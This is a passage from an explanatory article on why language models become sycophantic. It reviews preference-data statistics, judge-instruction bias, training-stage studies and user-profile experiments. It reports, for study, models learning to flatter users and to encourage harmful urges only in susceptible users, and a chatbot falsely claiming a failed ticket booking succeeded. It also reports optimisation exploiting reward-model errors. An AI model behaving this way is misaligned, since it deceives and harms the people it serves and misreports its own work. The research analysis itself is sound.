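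### Other sources of agreement

Human preference data contain a modest bias towards agreeing with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much responses in three datasets validated the user.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
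| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference is legitimate, since users are often right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response won more often in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, and slightly less often in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, so the choice of raters and instructions may matter.

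Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that annotators teach models to flatter. But a weak preference can have a large effect after optimisation. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the pairs in Anthropic's data. A reward gap of 0.35 would match this rate and, at λ = 0.1, would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by 35. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so they did not test this effect.

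They did test training with an automated judge. They searched for and selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained a small language model under two sets of grading instructions, one that emphasised the value and one that favoured its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. By then, the difference was positive for all 20 values, whereas randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The result shows that optimisation can amplify a bias in written instructions without any human labels, but it doesn't show how often developers write biased instructions.

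Some sycophancy appears before a model learns from preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every model trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and the shift was generally larger when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

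Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, the untuned models mostly kept it. All later versions gave in more often, including those that had only learned to imitate example responses. Training on preferences then reduced the problem in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models. Yao and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and mainly models with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger chatbots may behave differently in open conversation. Still, their results mean that a model's sycophancy isn't enough evidence that its preference labels were at fault.

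### Susceptible users

A model may also learn which users to flatter. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

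Such a small minority would hardly affect ratings pooled across all users. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while everyone else approves of them 10% and 80% of the time. Overall approval is then 12% for encouragement and 79% for sound advice. But conversations often contain clues about the user, and a model that recognises them earns the most approval by giving harmful encouragement to susceptible users and sound advice to everyone else.

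In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on standard safety benchmarks, which had barely detected the original problem.

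Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that some would reward harm. Their experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but it doesn't measure how common such feedback is among real people. Meta's later experiment with real reactions produced milder side effects, but its published results don't compare how the assistant treated more and less susceptible users.

More recent evidence shows that released models do adjust how much they agree depending on the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from a particular fictional user, written to elicit unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect. The matching profile increased sycophancy without any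 new training, which makes OpenAI's remark about memory more plausible. Tests without a user profile can therefore underestimate the problem.

### Telling three explanations apart

Approval can favour the wrong response because binary labels don't record how strongly users prefer one response to another. In the earlier example, the medical chatbot's confident answers were usually slightly better but occasionally dangerous. Asking users how much better or worse one response is than another could correct the result.

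That remedy fails if users approve of responses that don't help them. Automated tests of sycophancy provide little evidence on this, because none of the measures reviewed in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) tested how people perceive the behaviour. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

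The experiment measured participants' intentions, not whether they later apologised. Participants gave graded ratings, which still favoured the sycophantic chatbot, so the loss of preference strength in binary labels can't explain the result. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern in a second experiment with hypothetical conflicts. The false booking confirmations in the simulation have a similar cause. Users approve of them only until they discover that they have no ticket.

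A third possibility is that users judge ordinary responses well, but optimisation finds unusual responses that the reward model overrates. Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot is the clearest example, since its predicted win rate rose to a record while engagement per active user fell. Real users in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update liked it, so errors in predicting their approval are unlikely to be the whole explanation there. The test can't distinguish between the other two possibilities, because it didn't record how strongly users felt or whether the advice helped them.

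| Finding | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Thumbs favour one response, but the same users' average stated strengths favour the other | Labels lose preference strength |
| Thumbs and stated strengths agree at the time, but later judgments or outcomes favour the other response | Users approve of what doesn't help them |
| New users approve of the trained model less than the reward model predicts, and the shortfall grows with further training | Optimisation exploits errors |

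The increase in goodbyes at Meta illustrates why the last test needs fresh ratings. Love reactions rose overall, so the reward model was partly right. If the additional goodbyes also received many Love reactions, users were approving of something that cut conversations short, but if they received few, training had exploited a coincidence in the old data.

More than one explanation can apply at once. Users may slightly overrate flattery, and a weak penalty may then let that small bias produce a model that flatters them regularly. To measure how much each one contributes, a developer could collect both thumbs ratings and stated preference strengths from the same users, then train separate models on each type of data at several values of λ. New users would rate the models' advice immediately and again a few weeks later, once they knew how it had turned out.
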